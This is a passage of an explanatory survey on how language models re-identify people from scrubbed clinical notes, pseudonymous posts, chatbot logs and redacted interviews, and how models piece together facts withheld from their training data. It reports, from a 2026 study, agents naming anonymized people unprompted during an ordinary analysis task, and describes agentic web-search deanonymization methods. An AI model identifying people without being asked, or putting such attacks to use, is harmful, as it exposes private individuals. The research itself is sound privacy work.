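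About a third of the bias survived redaction. This model was not pretrained on web text and never saw race as a label, so it learned only from the sanitized notes and the treatment decisions. It learned to treat patients differently according to words associated with race, although it did not learn to name anyone's race. A model can still act on an attribute removed from its training text if the outcome it is learning to predict depends on that attribute.

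### From six guesses to one patient

Knowing a patient's borough and sex is far from knowing their name. In the second stage of their experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared the six predictions for each note with a database of patients, kept everyone who matched, and picked one person at random. The chance of success is

P(re-identified) = P(G) × 1/|Ω|

Here P(G) is the chance that the right patient is in the matching group, and |Ω| is the number of people in that group.

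An attacker who accepts more than one value of an attribute is more likely to get a group that includes the right patient, but less likely to pick that patient from the group. For example, if the top predictions leave a group of 20 that includes the patient 5% of the time, the chance of success is 0.05 × 1/20, or 0.25%. Also accepting the second most likely borough might raise the 5% to 7% but double the group to 40 people, which would lower the chance of success to 0.175%. Jiang and colleagues tried all 5,760 combinations of how many values to accept for each attribute. The best one gave the success rate of 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% from guessing the most common values for everyone.

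Jiang and colleagues don't state how many people were in the database, but it was probably a list of the roughly 17,000 test patients, not of all 170,283. The paper describes an attack on about 17,000 patients, and the baseline's success rate also points to a database closer to that size. A program that makes the same guess for every patient always selects the same group. If the database has N people, the right patient is in that group |Ω|/N of the time, so the chance of success is |Ω|/N × 1/|Ω|, or 1/N, whatever the group. The baseline's success rate of 0.0091% is about one in 11,000, which implies a database of about 11,000 people. This estimate is approximate because Jiang and colleagues calculated P(G) by multiplying the success rates for the six attributes, as if these were independent.

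At a rate of 0.34%, an attacker with a list of 17,000 would get about 58 correct matches and nearly 17,000 wrong ones, with no simple way to tell them apart.

Jiang and colleagues gave their attacker several advantages. The attacker had labeled notes from the same hospital to train on and a list of every patient. The list also had to show when each patient's note was written and how the patient was insured. Voter rolls, which the researchers mention as a source, give names, addresses, birth dates and sex, but not hospital visits or insurance. Someone who worked at an insurer or billing company, or who had bought stolen hospital records, might have such a list.

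An attacker can sometimes work with an incomplete list. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) presents a method for estimating how likely a particular match is to be correct, even when most of the population is missing from the data. An attacker could use such estimates to keep the few promising matches and discard the rest.

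In other respects, the attack was weaker than it could have been. It did not use age, although Safe Harbor allows ages up to 89 to stay. Ingrid Solberg's age, 67, is in her note, and dividing each matching group by exact age would make it many times smaller. The attacker also did not look for unusual details within the group. If 20 women matched the predictions for Solberg's note and one of them was a retired harbor pilot, an attacker who used that detail would not have to choose at random.

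### A longer list of candidates

Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% success rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and conclude that accepting such a risk would expose "over 800,000 individuals". They also apply it to MIMIC-IV, where it would expose about 170 patients. Both estimates assume that the success rate stays the same however many people the attacker has to choose from.

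By the formula, if the list were ten times as long with the same mix of patients, the predictions would be right just as often, but each matching group would have ten times as many people. The rate would therefore fall from 0.34% to 0.034%. The number of correct matches would still be about 58, even on a single national list with the same six attributes.

The figure of 800,000 would be reasonable if the attacker had thousands of separate lists, each with about 17,000 people, and knew which list to search for each note. This is partly plausible, because a buyer of de-identified notes often knows which hospital they came from. But a large hospital has far more than 17,000 patients; NYU Langone has 170,283. A national attacker could also predict more places than five boroughs, which would make the groups smaller, but how well a model could do that from scrubbed notes is unknown.

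Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) point out that identification methods always become less accurate as the number of candidates grows, although developers often test them on small groups. Their paper, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, proposes a formula for predicting how a method that works in a small test will perform on a large population.

How fast accuracy falls depends on how detailed the data are. Using three months of people's location data, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye found in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) that the risk fell only slowly as more people were added to the dataset. A long record of someone's movements is usually unique, so adding a million strangers rarely adds a match. Accuracy falls much faster with six attributes that have 5,760 possible combinations,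 because in any large city many people share each combination. A full clinical note lies somewhere between these extremes. Most of its details are common, but a few together may describe only one person in the country.

### Matching whole notes to patients

An attacker can also use a language model to match a redacted note directly to the patient it describes. In 2024, researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine tested one such method, called DIRI, on notes redacted with three different scrubbers, including Philter. Of the three, ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical text, protected patients best. DIRI still picked the right patient for 9% of the notes after ClinicalBERT had masked every identifier it detected.

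That is more than 25 times Jiang and colleagues' rate. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different patients and success also depends on how many candidates the attacker chooses from. But a method that can use any detail in a note has an obvious advantage over one that uses only six details.

Some of the 9% may be due to identifiers that ClinicalBERT failed to detect and mask. A single remaining surname would be enough to match a note. To find out how much of the 9% these identifiers explain, researchers would need to repeat the attack on notes from which people had removed every identifier by hand. The percentage would also be lower on a longer list, though it might fall slowly if the matches depend on unusual combinations of details.

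Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on scrubbed hospital notes with a much larger model. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) uses models that reason step by step, but tests them on court rulings and Wikipedia articles. Ronaghi and colleagues trained a model with about 80 times as many parameters as BERT, but they used identified notes and left de-identified ones to future work. Citing Jiang and colleagues, they warn that a patient's occupation, family and history can make sensitive facts recoverable after scrubbing.

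Jiang and colleagues expect a larger model with access to web search and social media to do considerably better. This is likely for patients like Solberg, whose notes include details that also appear online. It is less likely for patients whose notes describe only a common illness and its treatment, because even a better model cannot distinguish between people who match a note equally well.

### The dispute over Safe Harbor

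Jiang and colleagues argue that Safe Harbor equates anonymity with removing 18 kinds of identifier, which is only a method for achieving it. They want hospitals to match access to risk, check the researchers who receive sensitive notes, and conduct regular audits afterward. They also propose telling patients that de-identification reduces the risk of exposure but doesn't eliminate it, and marking shared datasets so that investigators can trace a leak.

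HHS defends the rule in guidance that followed a 2010 workshop and so could not address language models. HHS accepts that some patients could be identified. It designed Safe Harbor to be simple enough for a hospital to apply without a statistician. It also stresses that a distinctive record is harmless until someone connects it to a name. A series of blood pressure readings may be unique to one patient, but few people have access to a copy with the patient's name on it.

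The New York results do little to weaken this last argument. The attack needed a list of named patients with details of their visits, and even with a complete list it failed more than 99% of the time. DIRI's result is harder to dismiss, since one note in eleven is not a small risk. But DIRI also started from a hospital's own patients, and the people most likely to have such a list already have access to medical records.

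HHS also allows a hospital that knows of studies like these to release its notes, because it does not expect the hospital to assume that every recipient has the skills of a research team. That reasoning is weaker now that skill is not much of a barrier. Jiang and colleagues used a small, freely available model, which did better than guessing with 1,000 labeled notes. The protection now depends mainly on how hard it is to get labeled notes and a list of names.

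The rule is also weak on free text. HHS warns that an account of a patient's history or lifestyle "may provide context that readily allows for patient identification", but a hospital has to act on this only if it actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone. It won't learn this if nobody reads the notes before release, so the provision is less likely to stop a hospital that scrubs millions of notes automatically than one that checks a few hundred by hand.

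HIPAA's other route, expert determination, is better suited to these risks. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they have, and can require a contract that forbids re-identification. Safe Harbor allows such a contract but doesn't require one. An expert could also run an attack like DIRI on a sample of the notes before approving their release. Much of what Jiang and colleagues recommend is therefore possible under existing law. Neither their experiment nor the DIRI study tested notes that an expert had approved.

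For expert determination, the law requires the risk to be "very small" but sets no number, so one expert might accept a success rate of 0.34% and another reject it. HHS's examples of low and high risk help little, because they measure the share of the US population that a set of details would single out, not the success rate on one hospital's list.

Some experts limit their approval to a fixed period, because technology and the available data change. When the period ends, the hospital needs a new review before it releases more data. But recipients may keep the notes they already have, and someone with a better model can attack those copies years later.

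## Inferring authors' attributes and identities from ordinary writing

Jiang and colleagues had to give their model labeled hospital notes before it could predict a patient's borough. A large general-purpose model can often guess where a forum commenter lives without such examples, because it has already learned from the web how people in different places talk, what they pay for things and which exams they take. With a search engine, it can sometimes also find the commenter's name.

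### What one comment gives away

Consider an invented comment, posted under a pseudonym in autumn 2026:

> Rent's £600 for a one-bed, but it's outwith the centre, so every morning the bus crawls past that old polar ship. Still beats school. I sat my Nat 5s, and then covid cancelled my Highers the year after.

The comment contains no personal name, place name or date, but a well-informed reader can work through its clues:

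- The pound sign points to the United Kingdom, and a one-bedroom flat for £600 is very unlikely to be in London.
- "Outwith", meaning "outside", is common in Scotland and rare elsewhere.
- Scotland's best-known polar ship, the *Discovery*, is a museum in Dundee.
- National 5s and Highers are Scottish school exams that pupils usually take a year apart, at about 16 and 17. Scotland cancelled both in 2020 and again in 2021. Someone who sat the first and lost the second a year later must have been due to take Highers in 2020, and is now probably 22 or 23.

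These clues overlap. "Outwith" adds almost nothing once the reader has seen "Highers", and the ship alone is almost enough to identify the city. A scrubber that deleted sums of money would remove "£600" without changing the guess.

The knowledge behind the guess comes from encyclopedia articles, rental listings and news about exams, and none of it concerns this writer. It is part of K in the earlier formula, which stands for everything the model learned from other text. Scrubbing every forum comment in a training corpus would leave that knowledge in place. To prevent the guess, a developer would have to remove the link between the ship and Dundee from the whole corpus.

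People are poor at noticing such clues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments and asked which of eight attributes a model could infer from each. The participants' answers were only slightly better than chance.

### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit users

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test of whether language models can infer authors' attributes from ordinary writing. In one example, a commuter complained about always getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers at many intersections make this right turn from the left lane.

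The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums likely to reveal personal details. They spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labeling the users' attributes. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They could see which forum each comment came from and look things up for the hardest cases, while the models got only the comments. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

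| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

When GPT-4 could give three guesses, one was right 95.2% of the time. The smaller Llama 2 models scored lower, at 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

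These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, not with what the users would have reported about themselves. They also cover only attributes that a human could infer. The researchers were reasonably sure of about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (520 users with eight attributes each). GPT-4's accuracy on the rest is unknown and probably much lower.

Staab and colleagues then scrubbed the comments with a commercial Microsoft tool, which removed every location, person, organization, event, date, age, number and sum of money that it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. GPT-4 may have inferred some of the remaining locations from place names that the tool missed, but the results by difficulty suggest that it inferred many of them from context. Where the text had stated the attribute more or less directly, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%.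 At the middle level of difficulty, it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

The researchers report an even smaller drop for the hardest labels, from 69.2% to 61.5%, but this is a drop from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 13. They also checked whether GPT-4 had memorized the comments, which had been public for years, and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

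Later tests give similar figures when a model reads a person's whole history. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users whose profile tags gave their age and sex, and removed comments that stated either directly. GPT-4o, prompted the way Staab and colleagues had done, was right 92.1% of the time. The paper's own method, which maps each user's posts as a network of linked facts, scored 84.6% but showed which posts supported each guess, typically only about 3% of the user's posts. An age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

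Conversations with chatbots can be just as revealing. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred attributes, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. The first figure is more informative because three guesses cover most of the possibilities when an attribute has only a few values.

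In a side experiment, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) tested whether models could infer an author's demographics from the text of a single post. Claude identified race correctly 79% of the time, but 79% of the authors were White, so a program that always answered "White" would have done equally well. For six attributes, accuracy was no better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused to answer for at least three quarters of the posts.

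These results are compatible because a random post seldom contains a clue like the polar ship, while a history of several hundred posts is likely to contain a few. Researchers who test on histories also tend to select people whose attributes are known or easy to infer.

High accuracy may also come from information outside the writing. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) concludes that three models with web access inferred gender mainly from account holders' names. Ordinary scrubbing would remove those names.

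### ChatGPT histories from four countries

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella paid crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan in February 2026 to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey. Their data was better than most because the correct answers came mostly from the users themselves. The raw collection had 1.24 million messages, and 34.5% of them contained personal information.

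The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from 2024, to flag messages in which users described themselves, such as "As a 25 year old woman, what should I do?". They removed these messages, leaving 1,057 users with enough text. The same model then predicted each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

They report weighted F1, an average of each group's F1 score weighted by the group's size. The model labeled 237 users as women, of whom 181 were women, so its precision P was 0.76. There were 360 women in all, so its recall R was 0.50. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), or 0.61 for women. For the 697 men it was 0.84, and the weighted average is

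(360 × 0.61 + 697 × 0.84) / 1,057 = 0.76

The table compares the model with a program that always gives the most common answer and with a conventional classifier trained on labeled histories.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Trained classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model usually needed little text to infer country and gender. For the median user it classified correctly, the first 5% of messages was enough for an answer that stayed correct as more messages were added. For age, the median user required the first 70%.

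The country result is the most striking, but it may depend heavily on place names. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities with a tagger, but in their description of the method they use the tagger only to count what users disclose. The filter that selected messages for the predictions looked for statements about the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. A question about bus times in Lahore contains no such statement, so it would probably have stayed in the data. The filter did catch some clues to location, since about 11% of the flagged messages concerned where users lived or traveled.

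Language was another clue, since most Brazilians write in Portuguese and nobody else in the study had an obvious reason to. The researchers therefore go too far when they attribute the remaining signal to style, topics and "linguistic nuance alone". They could test this claim by masking every place name and translating all the messages into English before repeating the predictions.

Place names matter less for inferring gender and age, and the gains there were smaller. The model guessed gender correctly for 76% of users, compared with 66% for always answering "man". It guessed the age bracket correctly 52% of the time, compared with 40% for always answering "25–34".

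For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had search and video histories. YouTube searches predicted religion better than ChatGPT messages did (0.83 against 0.71), while ChatGPT messages were better for predicting age, education and voting preference.

### Recovering a fact or applying a stereotype

The averages conceal large differences between groups.

| Group | Users | Correctly identified |
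|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and gave unusable answers for most of the other women it missed. It misclassified only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not identify any user aged 45 or over, even when given the full history.

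Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the short explanations the model wrote before its answers, and found four recurring assumptions. The model treated technical topics as a sign that the writer was a man, technical skill as a sign that they were from a Western country, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and an interest in current technology as a sign that they were young. A model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, but here the model's errors fit its explanations.

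A model recovers a fact when its guess depends on something that distinguishes the user from others, such as writing in Portuguese. It applies a stereotype when it makes the same guess about everyone who shares a broad trait. If a man and a woman ask the same question about Linux and the model guesses that both are men, it is right about one of them, but the guess gives almost no information about either.

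An attacker would learn more about a user's gender when the model answered "woman" than when it answered "man". Before reading any messages, the attacker would know that 34% of these users were women. An answer of "woman" raised that probability to 76%, while an answer of "man" raised the probability of a man only from 66% to 79%. A program that ignored the messages could have identified most of the men the model identified correctly.

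Some of these errors come from base rates rather than prejudice. Nobody told the model that all the users lived in four countries, and among ChatGPT users in general, "United States" may be a sensible guess for a fluent English speaker who gives no other clue. The researchers also overstate this pattern in their introduction, where they write that the model misidentified about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis as American or British. The model got the country wrong for about 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis, but it guessed the United States or Britain for only 113 users from all four countries. Many of its other wrong guesses were India.

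Base rates explain less of the age result. Only 6% of the users were 45 or over, so a cautious guesser would seldom choose that bracket, but a model detecting real evidence of age should have identified a few of them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on texts chosen because their style did not match the author's age. The models misjudged the ages, and their confidence was poorly calibrated. Because the texts were meant to be difficult, the results show how models fail but not how often they would fail on ordinary writing.

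This distinction affects how to interpret a high score when evaluating sanitization. Removing more clues can protect people whose attributes a model infers correctly. It does not help a woman whom an advertiser's model misclassifies as a man, and the model may rely more on its assumptions when it has fewer clues.

### From a text to a name

Millions of people can share the same country, gender and age. To name one of them, an attacker needs a public source that links a name to those details, and web search can provide one.

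Several 2026 studies tried to identify participants in interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published in December 2025. An automated interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 scientists who discussed published research and had a model with web search look for the publications. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists. They also tried to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links, names and other direct identifiers.

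Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used search histories that AOL had published in 2006 without users' names. They chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, leaving out any in which users had plainly identified themselves.

| Study | Texts | Judged correct | Judged wrong | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews | 6 | 1 rejected as uncertain | under $0.50 |
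| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews | 9 | 2 | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | 226 | 25 | $1 to $4 |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 search histories | 10 | not reported | not reported |

Each attempt on an interview took Li about four minutes. This speed may matter more than the success rate, because an attacker can try thousands of texts and keep the few successes.

Only the Hacker News test had known identities to check the matches against. For the interviews and search histories, the researchers checked the matches by hand, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify their figure. Some of Li's matches led to a paper with several authors, which narrows down who gave the interview but doesn't identify the person.

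The Hacker News users were unusually easy targets because they had chosen to make their identities public and their edited profiles still named employers and associates. Lermen and colleagues warn that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. The interview percentages also need careful reading, because 6 scientists are 25% of 24 but about 5% of 125.

Two studies tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53 interviews, about 4%, that led to one person or a small group. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a stricter rule, accepting a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four separate runs, which left 43. Of the 72 interviews for which the model had named someone, about 30 failed this test or produced only low-confidence matches. Someone who relied on a single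 run could easily have identified the wrong person.

Li reported the problem to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published. Anthropic described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

An agent may also name people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave models an anonymized source, a second source with names, and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

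### What search adds

To measure errors properly, Wen and Li needed texts whose subjects they knew, so they generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They then removed the direct identifiers. The best five of 15 model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three openly available models did so in 15% to 28% without search.

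Those three models had enough knowledge from training to recognize some of the people. For one of them, Kimi K3, the order of events shows what search contributed. If the model searched for a name before any result mentioned it, the name must have come from its training or its own reasoning. If the name appeared in the results first, the model probably found it there.

| How Kimi K3 reached the right name | Share of interviews | Still right without search |
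|---|---|---|
| Searched for the name before any result showed it | 22.4% | 81% |
| Found the name in a result, then searched for it | 19.1% | 25% |

Search therefore supplied names the model did not know and confirmed names it had already guessed. Confirmation made the model more confident, and its confident, correct answers covered 39.4% of the interviews with search, compared with 12.3% without. In the earlier formula, a search engine enlarges K when the model reads the text, so a limit calculated from the training data no longer applies.

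Finding the right page was the main obstacle. When the subject's name appeared in the results, the models identified the person 91% of the time, but the best setup retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews.

Models that could search also produced many false names. In the six strongest setups, 18–45% of the suggested names were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model gave with high confidence, the share rose to 89–97%. An attacker can therefore discard most of the errors without knowing the correct names.

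The people in this test had public profiles, and many were journalists or filmmakers, so the success rates do not apply to the general population. On average, a model confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's field, university and publications usually identify one person, while all the actors in a film share the same credit.

Whether a search could identify Ingrid Solberg would similarly depend on whether anyone had happened to write about her. If a Duluth newspaper had run a story about a woman retiring as a harbor pilot, a search might connect it to her scrubbed note.

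A longer list of candidates protects people less here than it did in the New York experiment, because years of comments contain far more detail than a borough and a type of insurance. Lermen and colleagues also matched LinkedIn profiles to scrubbed Hacker News accounts from a fixed list, without web search. With 1,000 accounts on the list, their method found 68% of the matches with 90% of its answers correct. With 89,000 accounts, it still found 55%.

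Standard scrubbing reduces the risk but leaves much of it. Li and colleagues ran the scrubber Presidio on the 53 interviews they had matched, and three models with web search still identified between 26 and 40 of them. Wen and Li ran it on 143 synthetic interviews that at least one model had already solved. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still named the right person in 85% of the interviews. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and the years it took.

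## Piecing together a withheld fact from many training documents

A job, a project and a date in one text can be enough to identify its author. Clues can also be spread over many documents that each reveal little. Suppose a hospital replaces "Duluth" with City-12 in all its notes. In separate notes, one patient drove 150 miles from City-12 to see a specialist in Minneapolis, another crosses a bridge from City-12 to work in Wisconsin, and a third loads grain onto ocean-going ships in City-12. Each note fits many places, but only Duluth fits all three.

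A person could work this out by reading all three notes together, but a model may train on them thousands of steps apart, and the prompt may contain none of them when a user later asks about City-12. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for a model drawing a conclusion from facts it saw only in training.

### Why checking each document misses the fact

A reviewer who asked of each note whether it identified City-12 would approve all three. Even a perfect measure of what each document reveals can miss the fact completely. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a corpus contains three statements:

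- A + B is odd.
- B + C is odd.
- A + B + C is even.

From the first statement, we can tell that one of A and B is 1, but not which one, so A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each of the three statements has zero mutual information with A, with B and with C. But the first and third together imply that C is 1. It then follows from the second that B is 0, and from the first that A is 1. A rule that limits what each document may reveal therefore doesn't limit what can be deduced from the whole corpus.

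In other cases each document reveals a little. If a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8, one heads favors 0.8 by a ratio of 8 to 7. That raises the chance that 0.8 is correct from 50% to about 53%. No reviewer would notice this change, but the ratios multiply over hundreds of flips.

### Finding City 50337

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could combine such documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos random codes, such as City 50337 for Paris. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, because a document that put City 50337 a few kilometers from Versailles would have revealed that it was Paris.

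Each coded place was paired with 500 known cities in two kinds of question, each worded five ways. With some comparisons among the coded places, this came to 5,045 documents per place and 25,225 in all.

Suppose one document puts City 50337 about 6,600 km from Delhi. The city could be anywhere on a circle of that radius around Delhi. A second document puts it 6,000 km from Kinshasa, which gives another circle. The two circles cross near Paris and at a spot in the southern Indian Ocean. A third document, one of the researchers' own examples, puts the city 16,900 km from Sydney. The spot in the Indian Ocean is only about 7,800 km from Sydney, so Paris remains. A direction can replace the third distance. Another of the researchers' examples places City 50337 north of Kinshasa, which also rules out the Indian Ocean.

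The real task was harder because the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and then rounded it. This turns each circle into a band more than 400 km wide, so the three distances above would also fit Brussels. But by averaging over 500 such distances, an ideal calculation could place the city to within about ten kilometers.

GPT-3.5 did much worse than that. Its predicted distances to cities outside its training data were off by an average of 283 km. But when asked which city the code stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time, excluding refusals. The baseline was how often the model gave that city's name across questions about all the coded places. A model that guessed among the five cities would score 20%.

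The model could also use the identity it had inferred for City 50337 to answer other questions. When asked to choose a common food there from five dishes, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong ones came from neighboring countries. No training document mentioned food or countries, so the model had to combine the city's identity with what it had already learned about France.

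GPT-3.5 inferred the hidden city more easily when the city was famous. In earlier trials where the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large, well-known cities. They report that the model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. If the hidden city were Duluth, a model might likewise answer Minneapolis.

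### Coins, functions and hidden variables

Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact.

| Task | One training document | Hidden fact | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | The outcome of one flip | Whether the coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.8 | Always preferred 0.8, but more strongly when that was true |
| Functions | Usually one input and output of a coded function | The function's definition | About 65% for x − 1, almost never right for x + 5 |
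| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no code | Which two of five functions produced the data | Low, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of four to six coded variables is odd or even | Each variable's value, 0 or 1 | 80% on average, where guessing gives 50% |

The coin result shows a gap between what a model retains and what it can report. Telling 0.7 from 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model must combine at least that many documents. The researchers could identify which coins 22 of the 24 models had trained on by comparing how much probability each model gave to 0.8. But a user who asked for the bias would have got 0.8 whichever coins the model had trained on. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

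The failures were hard to predict. For x + 5, the model often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, as if it had learned that the function adds a small number but not which one. Yet in a separate run with larger constants, it could define x + 883. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including chance, but don't settle on one.

The parity task comes closest to the case where no document reveals anything alone, but some of its documents do reveal a variable. The researchers drew variables with replacement, so the same one could occur twice in a sum and cancel out. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. If the three lengths of sum were equally common, about 6% of the documents revealed one variable this way.

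The mixture task is the most relevant to ordinary text, which rarely attaches a unique code to whatever is missing. The low scores on it suggest that a stable label makes a missing fact much easier to recover, which is another reason consistent pseudonyms are riskier than bare masks.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers tested it on; they left out the functions task because of the cost. On coins, mixtures and parity, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the training data, but it was better at answering questions about what the data implied. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two models differ. On parity, the larger of two Llama 3 models was better at using the variables in some programs but worse at stating their values.

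The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model did no better than the baseline on places, coins and parity. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on places, but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

This comparison does not show that training is generally the better way to connect clues. Fine-tuning used thousands of documents, and the researchers did not let the model write out its reasoning when the documents were in the prompt. A model that can write out its reasoning could solve the circles step by step, though it might still fail. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models did not fully solve a task of inferring a hidden structure from the prompt, though many did much better than openly available models.

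### A new label for a known city

The only fact about Paris withheld from the fine-tuning documents was that City 50337 was its code. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris is, what people eat there and how far it is from Sydney. In the earlier formula, all this was part of K, the other training data. Every document also began with an instruction saying that a GPS company encodes real cities with IDs and that the model had access to their real names, which hinted at what kind of answer to look for.

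This is a realistic test for de-identified text. A hospital that replaces "Duluth" with "City-12" withholds the same kind of link between a code and a real place, and any model with general knowledge already knows about Duluth. The main difference is the number of clues, since few hospitals would publish 5,000 statements about where City-12 is.

Treutlein and colleagues compare the hidden city to a dangerous fact, such as how to make a pathogen, that a developer has censored from the training data. The distances are like hints that the developer left in. The analogy holds for this method of censorship, because deleting every document that states a fact can leave others that together imply it.

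It is weaker evidence that a model would recover the dangerous fact. Picking one of 5,000 cities requires about 12 bits, and the model only has to select something it can already describe. An unpublished laboratory procedure may involve many choices, and the model has no finished description of it to select. Some of those choices may depend on experiments that nobody has written up, in which case the remaining text doesn't imply them. The hints would also be scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

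The researchers acknowledge most of this. They think models of the time were unlikely to piece together withheld facts in safety-relevant cases, which would require much more complex reasoning. They add that the variety of ordinary training data could make the task either harder or easier. Experiments that filter whole hazardous topics out of training data test the analogy more directly.

### Is this reasoning or ordinary learning?

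Some readers of the paper objected that nothing in it is surprising. Before fine-tuning, the model already has an internal representation of Paris that lets it answer questions about the city. Each distance document slightly strengthens the connection between "City 50337" and that representation, because doing so improves the model's predictions. After thousands of documents, the model responds to the code much as it does to the word "Paris". On this view, calling the process "reasoning" overstates it.

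Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for something like this in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added parameters at a single layer. Whatever the text was about, these parameters pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction. The researchers then trained only a single list of numbers instead, which they added to the internal state wherever the code appeared, and this worked about as well. They propose that the direction steers the model toward a concept it already had.

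The direction that worked for a coded function was nothing like the one the researchers got by subtracting the model's internal state for the code from its state for the real function. Training again from a different random start produced another direction. When the researchers fine-tuned all the layers, the model learned the distances and functions but could hardly answer questions about what they implied. They suspect it had fitted the training data too closely.

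That failure partly answers the objection, because it shows that a model can predict the training documents well without being able to say what they imply. The objection doesn't matter to a hospital, which has lost the secret whether the model reasoned or merely learned, but it does matter for how far the results extend. If fine-tuning mostly attaches a label to something the model can already represent, success with Paris is little evidence that a model could recover facts it would have to construct from scratch.

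### Two documents instead of thousands

Models did far worse when they had to combine two particular facts. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot responds in German to all questions". They then asked a question in English as if addressing Pangolin, without mentioning German. The model passed if it answered in German. The other chatbots had tasks such as giving a country's telephone code.

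| What the model trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No descriptions (GPT-3) | 2% |
| 300 copies of each description (GPT-3) | 6% at most |
| 300 paraphrases of each description (GPT-3) | 17% |
| Two facts to combine (best model, LLaMA-13B) | 9% |

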